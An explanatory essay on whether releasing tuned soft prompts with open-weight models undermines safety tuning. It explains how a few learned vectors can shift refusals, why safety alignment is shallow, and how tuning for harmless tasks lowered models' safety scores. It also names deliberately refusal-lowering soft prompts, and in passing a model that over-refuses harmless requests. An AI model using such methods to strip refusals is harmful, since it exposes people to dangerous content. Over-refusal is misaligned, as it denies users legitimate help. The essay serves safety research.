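# Whether releasing tuned soft prompts with open weights weakens safety tuning

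## What a soft prompt is and what releasing one could weaken

A soft prompt is a short list of vectors that a developer tunes by machine learning and places in front of a language model's input. It adapts the model to a purpose, such as holding a conversation or writing code, without changing the model's weights. People publish soft prompts for models that anyone can download. Many of these models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but a soft prompt changes how a model responds, so it may also change what the model refuses. The question is whether publishing soft prompts with a downloadable model makes its safety training easier to undo and, if so, what developers and hosting sites should do about it.

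A soft prompt cannot alter the model file, and someone who has the file can change the model's behavior in other ways. Before we can use evidence to judge whether publishing a soft prompt "weakens" safety tuning, we have to specify what it would make worse, and compared with what.

### Tokens, embeddings and weights

Language models compute with numbers, so text must be converted before a model can process it. A tokenizer, a small program that comes with the model, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with an ID number. The model then looks up each ID in a large table to get the token's embedding, a list of numbers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, an embedding has 4,096 numbers. After the lookup, the model works only with embeddings. According to *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a program for running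 models on servers, a model can also process embeddings that match no token in its vocabulary. Qwen3-VL-8B can take any list of 4,096 numbers, and nearly all such lists correspond to no word. Soft prompts make use of this ability to process embeddings that match no token.

The table and the layers of calculation behind it consist of parameters, also called weights, which the developer sets during training. The developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text. Later, safety tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. For example, according to *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), Meta tuned Llama 3 for safety in two stages, first on example answers and then on pairs of answers in which one was preferable. The data had to make the model refuse unsafe requests without also refusing borderline ones that deserve an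 answer.

Safety tuning adjusts the same weights as the rest of training, so it produces no separate component, and anyone who downloads the weights also gets its effects. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, run them and change them, as with the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. If the weights are closed, the developer keeps the file and lets outsiders send requests to a server.

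### How developers tune a soft prompt

Ordinary prompting steers a model with written instructions, which restricts the writer to the words in the model's vocabulary. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped that restriction. In their method, prompt tuning, x stands for the embeddings of an input, y for the answer the developer wants, and t for a list of new vectors, each as long as an embedding. The developer looks for the t that minimises

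−log p(y | [t; x])

over a set of training examples, with the weights fixed. Here [t; x] means the new vectors followed by the input, and p(y | [t; x]) is the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer when it receives both. The whole expression measures error. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 an error of about 0.11, so lowering the error means making the wanted answer more likely.

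The developer starts with random vectors or copies of real embeddings, runs some examples through the model, and calculates how a small change to each number in t would change the error. The developer then shifts the numbers in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process. Lester and colleagues did this for 30,000 steps. Because the calculation runs backwards through every layer of the model, tuning a soft prompt this way requires access to the weights, even though it never changes them.

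Lester and colleagues tested the method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, with models of several sizes. With small models, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. With an 11-billion-parameter model, it did about as well, and even a soft prompt of a single vector gave strong results.

An older variant, prefix tuning, acts at every layer of the model instead of only at the input. Transformers, the usual type of language model, process text in layers, and at each layer every position in the text has a key and a value. Roughly, the key determines how much other positions attend to that position, and the value determines what information they get from it. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) learned keys and values for a few imaginary positions at every layer. The weights again stay fixed, but the developer sets some of the model's internal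 activations directly, whereas in prompt tuning the model computes them from the input. Training these numbers directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated them with a small helper network, which they then discarded. A prefix for describing tables in words had about 250,000 numbers.

P-tuning also uses a helper, a small encoder trained to produce the vectors so that they depend on one another. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which places the vectors at various points among the input tokens. After training, only the encoder's output is needed. The name covers two different practices. Liu and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed in their tests of factual recall, but in their SuperGLUE tests they tuned the weights together with the vectors, which produces a modified model plus a soft prompt. From here on, P-tuning means the version with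 fixed weights.

*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) groups all three methods into one family, and "soft prompt" here means what any of them produces.

The main alternative is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* for adapting very large models with fewer computing resources. A layer that used to multiply its input x by a weight matrix W₀ now computes W₀x + BAx, where B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W₀. Training changes only B and A. Engineers call parameters added inside a model in this way an adapter. The user can keep the adapter as a separate file, or add it into the weights (W = W₀ + BA) and save the result as an ordinary model file of the same size as before.

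A soft prompt does not merge into the existing weights in this way. Lester and colleagues explain that an adapter changes the function the network applies to its input, while prompt tuning leaves that function fixed and adds something to the input. Adapters can usually do more, and Hugging Face's guide *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* recommends them where prompt-based methods fall short.

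Developers can still store a soft prompt in a model file. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple added their learned vectors to the embedding table as a few extra rows and registered a new token for each, so standard serving software could run them. The original weights did not change.

### A 41-kilobyte file and who can use it

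A soft prompt of five vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, contains 20,480 numbers and takes up about 41 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the same precision, some 390,000 times as much. LoRA adapters are usually larger than soft prompts but still small compared with the model. Hu and colleagues' adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, while the model's weights took up 350 gigabytes.

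The size of a soft prompt's file is a poor guide to its effect. The Carnegie Mellon and Apple team taught Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs and industrial scans, from ten examples per domain. Between one and three vectors, 7,168 numbers on average, did as well as the best of six LoRA settings, which had 174.6 million trained parameters. However, the scores varied considerably from run to run, and the tests covered object detection and did not measure refusals.

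Using a soft prompt requires putting vectors directly into the model's input, which anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can do. A customer who sends text to somebody else's server cannot, because the server turns the text into token IDs and looks up an embedding for each ID in a table, so no text can produce a vector that isn't in the table. Some servers can also accept embeddings directly. vLLM has a setting for this that operators have to switch on, and its documentation advises them to do so only for trusted users, since input of the wrong shape may crash the system. Even with this setting on, customers can supply vectors only for the input layer, so they could not use a prefix in Li and Liang's sense, which needs access to every layer.

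Users with text-only access can't enter the vector itself, but they may be able to reproduce some of its effect by putting it into words. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to their learned vectors and found tight clusters of related words, though the vectors taken in sequence made little sense. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) got further in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* by training a second model to translate soft prompts into written instructions, which kept 32% of the original performance on average. The tasks were harmless, such as sorting sentences by topic, and it is unknown whether the figure would be similar for changes in refusal.

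A soft prompt also works properly only with the model it was tuned for, because the same numbers have different meanings in another model. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes moving soft prompts between models with a projector, a small network trained to convert vectors from one model's embedding space into another's. Without any conversion, a soft prompt can still have a small effect on a newer version of the same model. The Carnegie Mellon and Apple team loaded their vectors unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B and improved its detection score by 0.8 points, much less than on the original model.

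### What people publish

Soft prompts are a small part of what people share on Hugging Face. Taraghi and colleagues collected the records of 834,963 models there and found 49,982 that had both a label for parameter-efficient tuning (methods that train few parameters) and a valid configuration file. Of these, 48,007 used LoRA and 1,696, or about 3.4%, were soft prompts. The soft prompts included 640 made with prompt tuning, 608 with prefix tuning and 448 with P-tuning.

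This count has gaps. It misses soft prompts that people stored in some other form, for instance as extra rows in a model file. It gives no idea of how often anyone downloaded them. Still, with some 28 LoRA adapters for every soft prompt, the general picture would survive a fair amount of miscounting, and a rule that applied to soft prompts alone would leave most shared modifications untouched. (Hugging Face's software uses a file called "adapter_config.json" for all these methods, so on the site a soft prompt can pass for an adapter. Here "adapter" means LoRA and its relatives only.)

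The count also includes vectors with different purposes. A task soft prompt is tuned for a harmless purpose, such as conversation or coding. Any effect it has on refusals is a side effect, which its developer may not know about. Taraghi and colleagues found that harmless tuning lowered safety more often with prompt-based methods than with adapters.

A protective soft prompt is meant to make a model safer or more secure. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned five vectors to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or an email take over a model that reads them. They used the error measure given above and included such attacks in the training examples. They propose that model developers release vectors like these with the weights, so that users can put them before the input when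 security matters and leave them out otherwise.

Finally, there are refusal-lowering soft prompts, which somebody tunes on purpose to make a model refuse less.

All of these look the same from the outside, since each is a small table of numbers with a note of the method and the base model. Kongsomjit and colleagues could recover a description of the task in many cases, but it was so rough that a hosting site could hardly rely on it to sort harmless uploads from harmful ones. The site would have to trust the uploader's description or run the model with the vector in place and check the output.

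### Three things "weakens" could mean

A soft prompt doesn't change the weights of the safety-tuned model it is used with, so releasing one doesn't weaken the safety tuning in that sense. A user who removes the soft prompt has the original model back, including its refusals. The same is true of a prefix, and of vectors added to the embedding table as long as the new tokens aren't used. It is true of LoRA only while the adapter stays in a separate file. This is an advantage of soft prompts, and it may matter to a lawyer deciding what counts as a modified model, but it does little to protect people who talk to the model while the soft prompt is in use.

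The critic might instead mean that the weights and the vector together behave less safely than the weights alone. One can measure this by giving the model the same harmful requests with and without the vector and comparing how often it answers safely. The people most exposed are those acting in good faith, such as a company that adds a conversation vector to its customer service model and never finds out that the model now answers questions it used to refuse.

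The critic might instead have in mind someone who wants unsafe behaviour and now needs less effort to get it. That person already has the weights, and could tune a vector, train an adapter or look for a model that somebody else has altered. The published vector should therefore be compared with those alternatives, rather than with the model without the vector. The relevant measure is the effort saved, which is the effort needed for the easiest other way to get the same unsafe behaviour minus the effort needed to use the published vector.

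A soft prompt can make a model less safe without saving much effort for someone seeking harmful answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding vector lowers the share of safe answers from 92% to 85%. A company would have good reason to keep it out of a product for teenagers. But someone who wants one particular harmful answer gains little from it, since the model still refuses most such requests. If another method gets past nearly all refusals with about the same effort, the vector saves that person nothing. A measured drop in safety often doesn't show how much effort the vector saves.

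### The argument for concern

Put as premises, the case for worrying about published soft prompts runs as follows.

1. Soft prompts can change whether a fixed model refuses.
2. Published soft prompts do change it, or could.
3. Publishing them saves effort for people who want unsafe behaviour.
4. The saving is large beside what the alternatives cost.

If all of this holds, releasing soft prompts with open weights makes safety tuning easier to undo, and there is a case for rules specific to soft prompts.

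The claims about refusals can be tested by experiment, and together they are enough to show that some pairs of weights and vector behave less safely. Showing that published soft prompts do lower refusals would require testing published soft prompts. Taraghi and colleagues tuned their own models for their safety tests, using popular methods and datasets, and only counted the 1,696 uploads. Their results are therefore probably a decent guide to what one might find among the uploads, but not a survey of them. It is much easier to show that published soft prompts could lower refusals, but that claim supports much less. Nearly any file that changes a model's behaviour could lower its refusals, and few people would want to restrict all such files on that ground.

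Publishing a vector plausibly saves effort if it already does what the person wants, because downloading 41 kilobytes is less work than tuning. The computing saved may be modest, since Chen and colleagues tuned their five protective vectors in an hour on four data-centre GPUs. The knowledge and preparation saved are harder to estimate.

The argument depends mostly on how soft prompts compare with the alternatives, and this looks like its weakest part. Open weights also allow every other method of weakening safety tuning, whether or not anyone publishes a soft prompt. If one of those methods takes little more effort than a download, a published soft prompt saves little effort, however badly the model behaves with it. A defender of the argument can answer that someone who can run a model but doesn't know how to train one gains more from a ready-made file than an engineer does. This is a fair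 reply, but it applies to ready-made adapters too, and people publish far more of those. To make the argument specific to soft prompts, a defender would have to show that they offer such a person something that adapters and altered models do not.

Even if a released soft prompt would save a determined person little effort compared with other methods, there could still be good reason to test it before deploying it, since the harm to users who act in good faith does not depend on those other methods. The case for restricting publication depends much more on the effort saved.

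### Two cases that test the wording

Tuning a soft prompt in the usual way requires access to the model's weights. If the developer of a model with closed weights tuned one and put it online, outsiders could download the file but not use it, because the developer's server accepts only text and will not turn text into the soft prompt's vectors. Publishing it would therefore save outsiders almost no effort, whatever the model would do if someone ran it with the soft prompt.

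A published vector is useful mainly to people who hold the weights it belongs to, so the question needs to keep the words "with open weights". Somebody without those weights might still submit the vector to an operator that accepts embeddings from customers, translate it into words that keep part of its effect, or try to carry it over to an open model. In the first case, the operator's setting causes the harm, and changing that setting would fix the problem even if the vector stayed online.

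The second case is a model that never had safety tuning. Taraghi and colleagues included one, Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose documentation states that it "does not have any moderation mechanism". On a set of 330 harmful requests, it still gave safe answers 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Llama. A soft prompt cannot weaken safety tuning that the model never had, but it can remove the caution the model evidently picked up from the rest of its training. The largest drops in safety after prompt-based tuning occurred with Mistral.

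It makes more sense to compare the model's behaviour with and without the vector, wherever its caution came from, because a narrow reading of "safety tuning" would exclude those drops. But a published vector saves less effort for someone who wants harmful answers from Mistral, since they can already get them almost half the time by simply asking.

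## How a few learned vectors can change refusals in a fixed model

The concern starts from the claim that a soft prompt can change whether a model refuses without changing any of the model's weights. The prompt's learned vectors affect the rest of the text through attention, the step in which each position collects information from other positions. Working through a single attention step shows what the vectors can and can't do there.

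### One attention head with a prefix

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that do this collecting in parallel. For the current position, a head scores each position in view based on its key. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum to get shares that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the positions' values, weighted by those shares.

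Suppose the input has two tokens, A and B, with exponentiated scores of 6 and 2. A then gets 75% of the attention and B gets 25%. If A's value is (1, 1) and B's is (1, −3), the head's output is (1, 0).

Adding one learned prefix vector in front, with an exponentiated score of 2 and a value of (0, 1), raises the total from 8 to 10. A then gets 60% of the attention, B gets 20% and the prefix gets 20%, so the output becomes (0.8, 0.2).

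He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that the result always has the same form:

new output = (1 − λ) × original output + λ × prefix mixture

Here λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and the prefix mixture is the average of the prefix's values, weighted by the attention each one gets. With one prefix vector, the mixture is its value, so the example gives 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2). Adapters have a similar form, except that an adapter adds its correction to the original output instead of blending the two.

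The share λ varies by position. If the prefix's exponentiated score were 8 instead of 2, λ would be 0.5 and the output would be (0.5, 0.5). The same vectors can therefore greatly change how a model responds to some requests and barely change how it responds to others.

λ also depends on the length of the input. If the input grew to twenty tokens with similar scores, their total would be 80, and λ would fall from 0.2 to about 0.024. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) points out that a prefix has more effect when it is long compared with the input. All else equal, five vectors should therefore have less effect in a long conversation than on a short question, though tuning can offset this by producing keys that get high scores.

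This arithmetic describes prefix tuning, which sets keys and values directly at every layer. It also applies to prompt tuning, because most language models use causal masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Vectors placed before the user's request receive no information from it, so at every layer their keys and values are the same whatever the user types. They could be computed once and stored as a prefix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this equivalence layer by layer, provided that the input's tokens keep the same position numbers in both versions. Any limit on what prefixes can do therefore also applies to prompt tuning, though many prefixes match no soft prompt of this kind. The equivalence fails when P-tuning places vectors after part of the input, because those vectors pick up information from it.

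### What a prefix cannot change

In the example, A got three times as much attention as B both with and without the prefix. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that a prefix never changes such proportions within a layer, because it multiplies the attention on all the input's tokens by the same factor, 1 − λ. Fine-tuning can change them because it changes the matrices that produce the attention scores. A prefix is also limited to pushing the output in directions that its own values supply, and there are at most as many of these as there are prefix vectors.

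Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers that processed lists of digits. One model, trained only to sort digits in ascending order, did so correctly 91% of the time. After full fine-tuning, it sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a one-vector prefix instead, it scored 0%. The model's single attention head attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it start with the largest.

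A second model had learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. Adding a one-vector prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues think that the model works out all four answers in parallel and that the prefix biases it toward one of them.

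A prefix could produce a new behaviour if the model had already learned its parts. With a prefix of twelve vectors, a larger model learned to sort the digits and then add one with 93% accuracy, although its training had not included that combination. It reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit appeared. In a related test, a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters as the prefix learned to count with 92% accuracy, so the number of trained parameters was not the obstacle.

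Refusing a request is much more like choosing among known tasks than like learning to count. During pretraining, a model may learn how a dangerous process works, and during safety tuning it may learn to decline questions about it. A soft prompt then only has to affect which of the two responses the model gives. Petrov and colleagues similarly conclude that if prompts mostly bring out existing skills, the success of adversarial prompts suggests that safety tuning masks unwanted skills without removing them.

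Research on model internals gives some support to the idea that a few learned vectors can change refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's activations largely separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. A prefix moves activations along a small number of directions, so it could change refusals by moving them along this one. The algebra doesn't show whether tuned soft prompts actually work this way.

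Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found a similar limit with a different method. They treat a trained model as a predictor that spreads probability over the possible sources of its input and narrows that spread as evidence comes in. A prompt is extra evidence placed at the start. They trained small models on flips of coins with every possible bias. Six learned vectors were then enough for a transformer to make optimal predictions for a coin that landed heads 20% of the time, and they did better than the best six ordinary tokens. But when the coin was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, no soft prompt they tuned gave optimal predictions, while changing the weights could. Extra evidence moves such a model towards a single estimate of the bias, so a prompt can't leave it with exactly two possibilities.

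The limit on attention is looser in a model with many layers. A prefix changes the output of one layer, which is the input to the next, so it can change which tokens attend to which in later layers. In the two simplified layers that Petrov and colleagues analyzed, the prefix adds a constant and two terms to the attention score between two tokens, and each term depends on only one of the tokens. The original match between the two tokens still contributes to the score, but more weakly, whereas fine-tuning can change how the tokens are matched.

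Researchers also dispute how much the limit explains in large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that prefix tuning changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably but still performed badly, and concludes that fixed patterns are not the cause of the poor performance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows attention to move to the prefix and covers only one layer at a time. But it suggests caution in extending the explanation from digit sorting to modern chatbots, and Petrov and colleagues also leave open whether it extends that far.

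### Proofs that prompts can do anything

Some mathematical results seem to remove the limits. They show that a fixed model can be a universal approximator, meaning that with the right prompt it can approximate any function in some broad class as closely as desired. If this were true of ordinary language models and short soft prompts, it would be hard to claim that any behaviour was out of reach.

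Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that changing only the prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere. However, they chose the head's weights for this purpose, and they describe their construction for whole sequences as "highly unlikely to occur in transformers pretrained on real data".

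The prefix could also be extremely long. The length that their proof guarantees to be enough grows in proportion to

ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²)

where ε is the error allowed and m is the dimension of the sphere, which must be at least 8. For m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. A shorter prefix might do, since this is only an upper bound, but the proof gives no reason to expect such powers from five vectors.

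Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, proved universality with one attention layer and one head. The proof also requires suitable weights, and the layers after the attention step must be either extremely numerous or extremely wide. They also proved that the number of vectors needed to memorise a dataset to any desired precision grows exponentially with sequence length.

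Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that, for any smooth enough function, there is almost always a soft prompt that makes a network with one attention layer and random weights approximate it. Each vector in their prompt stores a sample input and its answer. The attention layer then averages the stored answers, giving most weight to the samples closest to the user's input.

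This works for an input of a single token, and the number of vectors needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions in which inputs vary. For the smoothest functions considered, and ignoring a minor factor, the squared error shrinks as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of vectors and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the squared error therefore takes four times as many vectors when d is 2 and 2,048 times as many when d is 20.

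In this construction, all the answers come from the prompt and none from the random network, so whoever builds the prompt must already have them. The proof therefore shows that a soft prompt can carry information into a model, but it doesn't support the idea that a soft prompt could draw out information the weights lack.

Soft prompts can draw a wider range of outputs from a model than text prompts can. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model, with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and got 24,426 different completions. By varying one learned vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and had not found them all. Genewein and colleagues used soft prompts to get even untrained transformers to predict coin flips well, and they say the limits of this effect are unclear. It is probably best to treat "soft prompts bring out existing skills"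 as a strong tendency with some theory behind it, not as a guarantee that a developer could rely on.

### Why refusal is an easy thing to change

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply to a harmful request. They compared the safety-tuned versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with the base versions, which had only been pretrained, by measuring how far apart the two versions' predictions were at each token of a set of harmful answers. The gap was large at the start and much smaller further on. Refusals would be harder to change with a soft prompt if safety tuning reshaped the whole reply.

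The tuned models also opened their refusals in nearly the same way each time. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To test the effect of these openings, Qi and colleagues made the base models start their replies with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. These models had no safety tuning, but pretraining had already made them likely to continue a refusal phrase with a refusal.

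Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train for safety. People who write example refusals rarely write one that starts halfway through a harmful answer. When developers instead reward the model for its own replies, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. As a result, the tuned models were much more likely to produce harmful content once a reply was under way without a refusal.

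A soft prompt can have a large effect just by changing which of a few opening tokens is most probable. It doesn't need to supply a harmful answer or guide every sentence of one, because the model's usual tendency to continue what it has begun produces much of the answer. A soft prompt can also strengthen refusals this way, since a vector that makes a refusal more likely to begin also makes it likely to continue.

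It also suggests how a task soft prompt could reduce refusals without anyone intending it. A vector tuned on coding examples makes the model more likely to start writing code immediately, and none of those examples calls for a refusal. Some of that tendency may carry over to harmful requests. Taraghi and colleagues' results, which come next, are the main evidence on how often it does.

Safety tuning need not be this shallow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, which training can partly counteract. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method made unsafe tokens less likely deep into the reply. At token positions 20 to 100, the paper's measure of suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under standard training. *ShallowDefend*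 (October 2026) still describes the safety tuning of current models as shallow, and proposes having the model assess the request before it commits to an answer.

Nguyen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a complete fix is close. They used three methods to train three base models to refuse, then examined how the trained models computed refusals. Training on written-out reasoning generally spread the refusal signal more gradually across the layers, while in two of the models the other methods concentrated it around the middle. But no method produced a model that distributed refusal well, kept its general ability and had behaviour that developers could correct with small edits. Trained with one method, Gemma-2-9B gave no harmful answers on one test but refused 31.6% of a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious.

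Deeper tuning would make refusals harder for a soft prompt to change, though probably not impossible. The model can attend to the vectors at every token of the reply, so they can keep affecting it, unlike an unusual opening phrase, which the model writes once. Their share of attention tends to shrink as the reply gets longer, so an effect that is strong at the first token may be weak by the hundredth. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signs of recognising harm get clearer as a harmful reply goes on, even when the model doesn't stop. If a developer connected those signs to refusal, the model would have many more chances to refuse.

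### Knowledge kept out of pretraining

Refusal is only one way to keep a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can also filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI note in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that filtering matters more for open weights, because users can remove safeguards or accidentally weaken them.

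A soft prompt should be much better at making a model willing to answer than at supplying knowledge the model lacks. If a fact isn't in the weights and the model can't work it out, it has to come from the vectors or the rest of the input. The five-vector soft prompt described earlier can hold at most 41 kilobytes, and tuning is unlikely to use that space efficiently. Tuning the vectors on the missing material also requires having it, and anyone who has it could paste it into the input as text instead.

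Petrov and colleagues' counting test supports the same conclusion, but it concerned a missing procedure, which isn't quite the same as a missing fact. For facts, the argument from information is stronger. That argument is weaker for adapters, which can be hundreds of times larger than soft prompts and change the model's computation directly.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. They conclude that removing whole domains of science or engineering can make safeguards last longer when people modify the model. Filtering for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies, such as toxicity or whether a model refuses, did not have this effect.

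This is roughly what the theory of soft prompts predicts. A tendency is a choice among things the model can already do, so a small change may restore it. The model may be able to reconstruct a narrow missing topic from related knowledge, much as the digit model combined sorting with adding one. When a whole field is missing, the model has far less to combine. This is an interpretation, and the filtering studies were not designed to test it.

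Filtering training data can also fail. One filter made no useful difference to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues could not determine why results differ so much between filters, partly because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. Another filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. In computer security, the skills for attack and defence overlap so heavily that it is unclear whether filtering can separate them. A model might also infer some of the missing material from the harmless documents that remain. The model still learns whatever a filter misses, and a soft prompt could help to bring it out.

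Even if a filter has kept a model from learning about a subject, a soft prompt could stop the model from refusing questions about it. The model would then answer with guesses, which would be of little use to the person asking, but a test that counts refusals would still show a clear loss of safety.

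## What happens to safety when prompts are tuned for harmless tasks

A developer who tunes a soft prompt for conversation or coding usually doesn't intend to change what the model refuses. Taraghi and colleagues tested whether refusals change anyway by tuning hundreds of models on harmless data and giving each one the same harmful requests. On average, the soft prompts made the models less safe, but the drop in safety varied widely, and some of it may reflect damage to the models' general ability.

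### Four models, four methods and 330 requests

Taraghi and colleagues experimented on the chat versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma (7 billion each). They adapted each model with two soft-prompt methods, prompt tuning and P-tuning, using 20 learned vectors. They also used two adapter methods, LoRA and IA³. IA³ learns vectors that scale some of the numbers passing through each layer.

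The training examples came from two popular collections of conversations, about 20,800 from each. The tuning used six combinations of data, learning rate, number of passes through the data and training style (imitating example answers, or learning from pairs of better and worse answers). Gemma had fewer combinations because one training style didn't work with it. Three runs of each combination gave 264 tuned models in total. Ten of them failed to produce valid output and 19 had become very bad at conversation, so the analysis covers the other 235.

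The safety test was HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests with 30 in each of 11 categories, such as malware, fraud and adult content. Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained to label content as safe or unsafe, judged the answers, and the safety score is the percentage it labelled safe. Before any tuning, Llama scored 93.94, Gemma 92.12, Qwen 83.94 and Mistral 55.15.

Llama answered 310 of the 330 requests safely, and Mistral answered 182. Each category has 30 requests, so one answer changes a category's score by 3.3 points. A ten-point drop in one category means three more unsafe answers, which could easily happen by chance in one run.

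### Soft prompts lowered safety and adapters mostly didn't

Across all 235 models, safety fell by 2.58 points on average, or eight to nine requests, and the change was not statistically significant. But this average combines methods with opposite effects. Prompt tuning and P-tuning each lowered safety significantly compared with the untuned models. IA³ raised it significantly, and LoRA's gain was just short of significance (p = 0.059).

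The results by category show the same split. P-tuning lowered average safety in all 11 categories and prompt tuning lowered it in seven, while LoRA and IA³ each raised it in six. In Taraghi and colleagues' direct comparisons, IA³ was safer than both kinds of soft prompt and LoRA was safer than P-tuning. The difference between LoRA and prompt tuning wasn't significant, so the results only partly support the general claim that adapters are safer than soft prompts.

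The spread matters at least as much as the average to anyone considering a particular soft prompt. The standard deviation of the change was 10.88 points (about 36 requests) for P-tuning and 3.08 points (about ten requests) for IA³. Knowing that a soft prompt came from P-tuning therefore gives only a rough idea of how it will affect a model's refusals.

The largest average drops were in child abuse content and adult content, two of the categories where the untuned models had been safest. Malware was the only category that improved significantly. The limits of the scale may explain part of this pattern. Three of the four models started at 100 for child abuse content, so they could not improve. Mistral gave only four safe answers out of 30 on malware before tuning, so its score could not fall much further.

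The choice of data, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data had no consistent effect on safety. Safety varied less when prompts were tuned on pairs of answers (standard deviation 3.45 points) than when they were tuned to imitate example answers (9.85 points), but average safety was similar. A developer could not have relied on any of these settings to avoid the problem.

Taraghi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 20,000 coding instructions, which gave another 96 models. This time the overall fall in safety was statistically significant, and soft prompts again caused the largest losses. The previous section suggested that a coding vector might reduce refusals by making the model more likely to start on the task at once. These results fit that explanation, but coding was no worse than conversation when the other settings matched, so the cause isn't specific to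 code.

### Prompt length and the choice of judge

Developers also choose how many vectors to tune. Soft prompts on Hugging Face commonly have 20, 50 or 100, so Taraghi and colleagues tried all three lengths with one of their training setups. Prompt tuning lowered safety by 6.3 points with 20 vectors, 8.2 with 50 and 13.2 with 100. This is roughly what one would expect, since a longer prompt tends to take a larger share of the model's attention.

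P-tuning did the opposite, lowering safety by 15.3 points with 20 vectors but raising it by 2.3 with 50 and 2.6 with 100. This change in direction is hard to reconcile with Taraghi and colleagues' conclusion that prompt length changes the size of the effects without overturning the broad pattern. None of the differences in safety between lengths was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with only four models. Still, the finding that P-tuning lowers safety in every category comes entirely from 20-vector prompts.

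An automated judge can also be wrong, so OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also labelled 19,800 answers from the same training setup. It ranked the methods in the same order as Llama Guard. It marked 32.5% of P-tuning answers unsafe, compared with Llama Guard's 34.1%, and 15.8% of LoRA answers, compared with 13.8%. Because this check included only tuned models, it supports the ranking of the methods better than the size of any drop in safety from the untuned models.

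Judging by the same check, the runs left out of the main analysis were probably less safe than the ones that remained. The check covered all three runs for every model, and Llama Guard marked 28.8% of the answers from prompt-tuned models unsafe, compared with an average of 18.7% for the untuned models. This is an increase of about ten points. After the exclusions, the main analysis reports a drop in safety of only 6.3 points for this setup.

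Of the 19 runs excluded for bad conversation, 13 were Llama with prompt tuning. Two more of Llama's 18 prompt-tuning runs had failed outright, which leaves at most three. Excluding broken models is reasonable, because few people would use them. But it means there is very little evidence for prompt tuning behind the finding that Llama's safety is stable under all four methods.

### An older study with a different ranking

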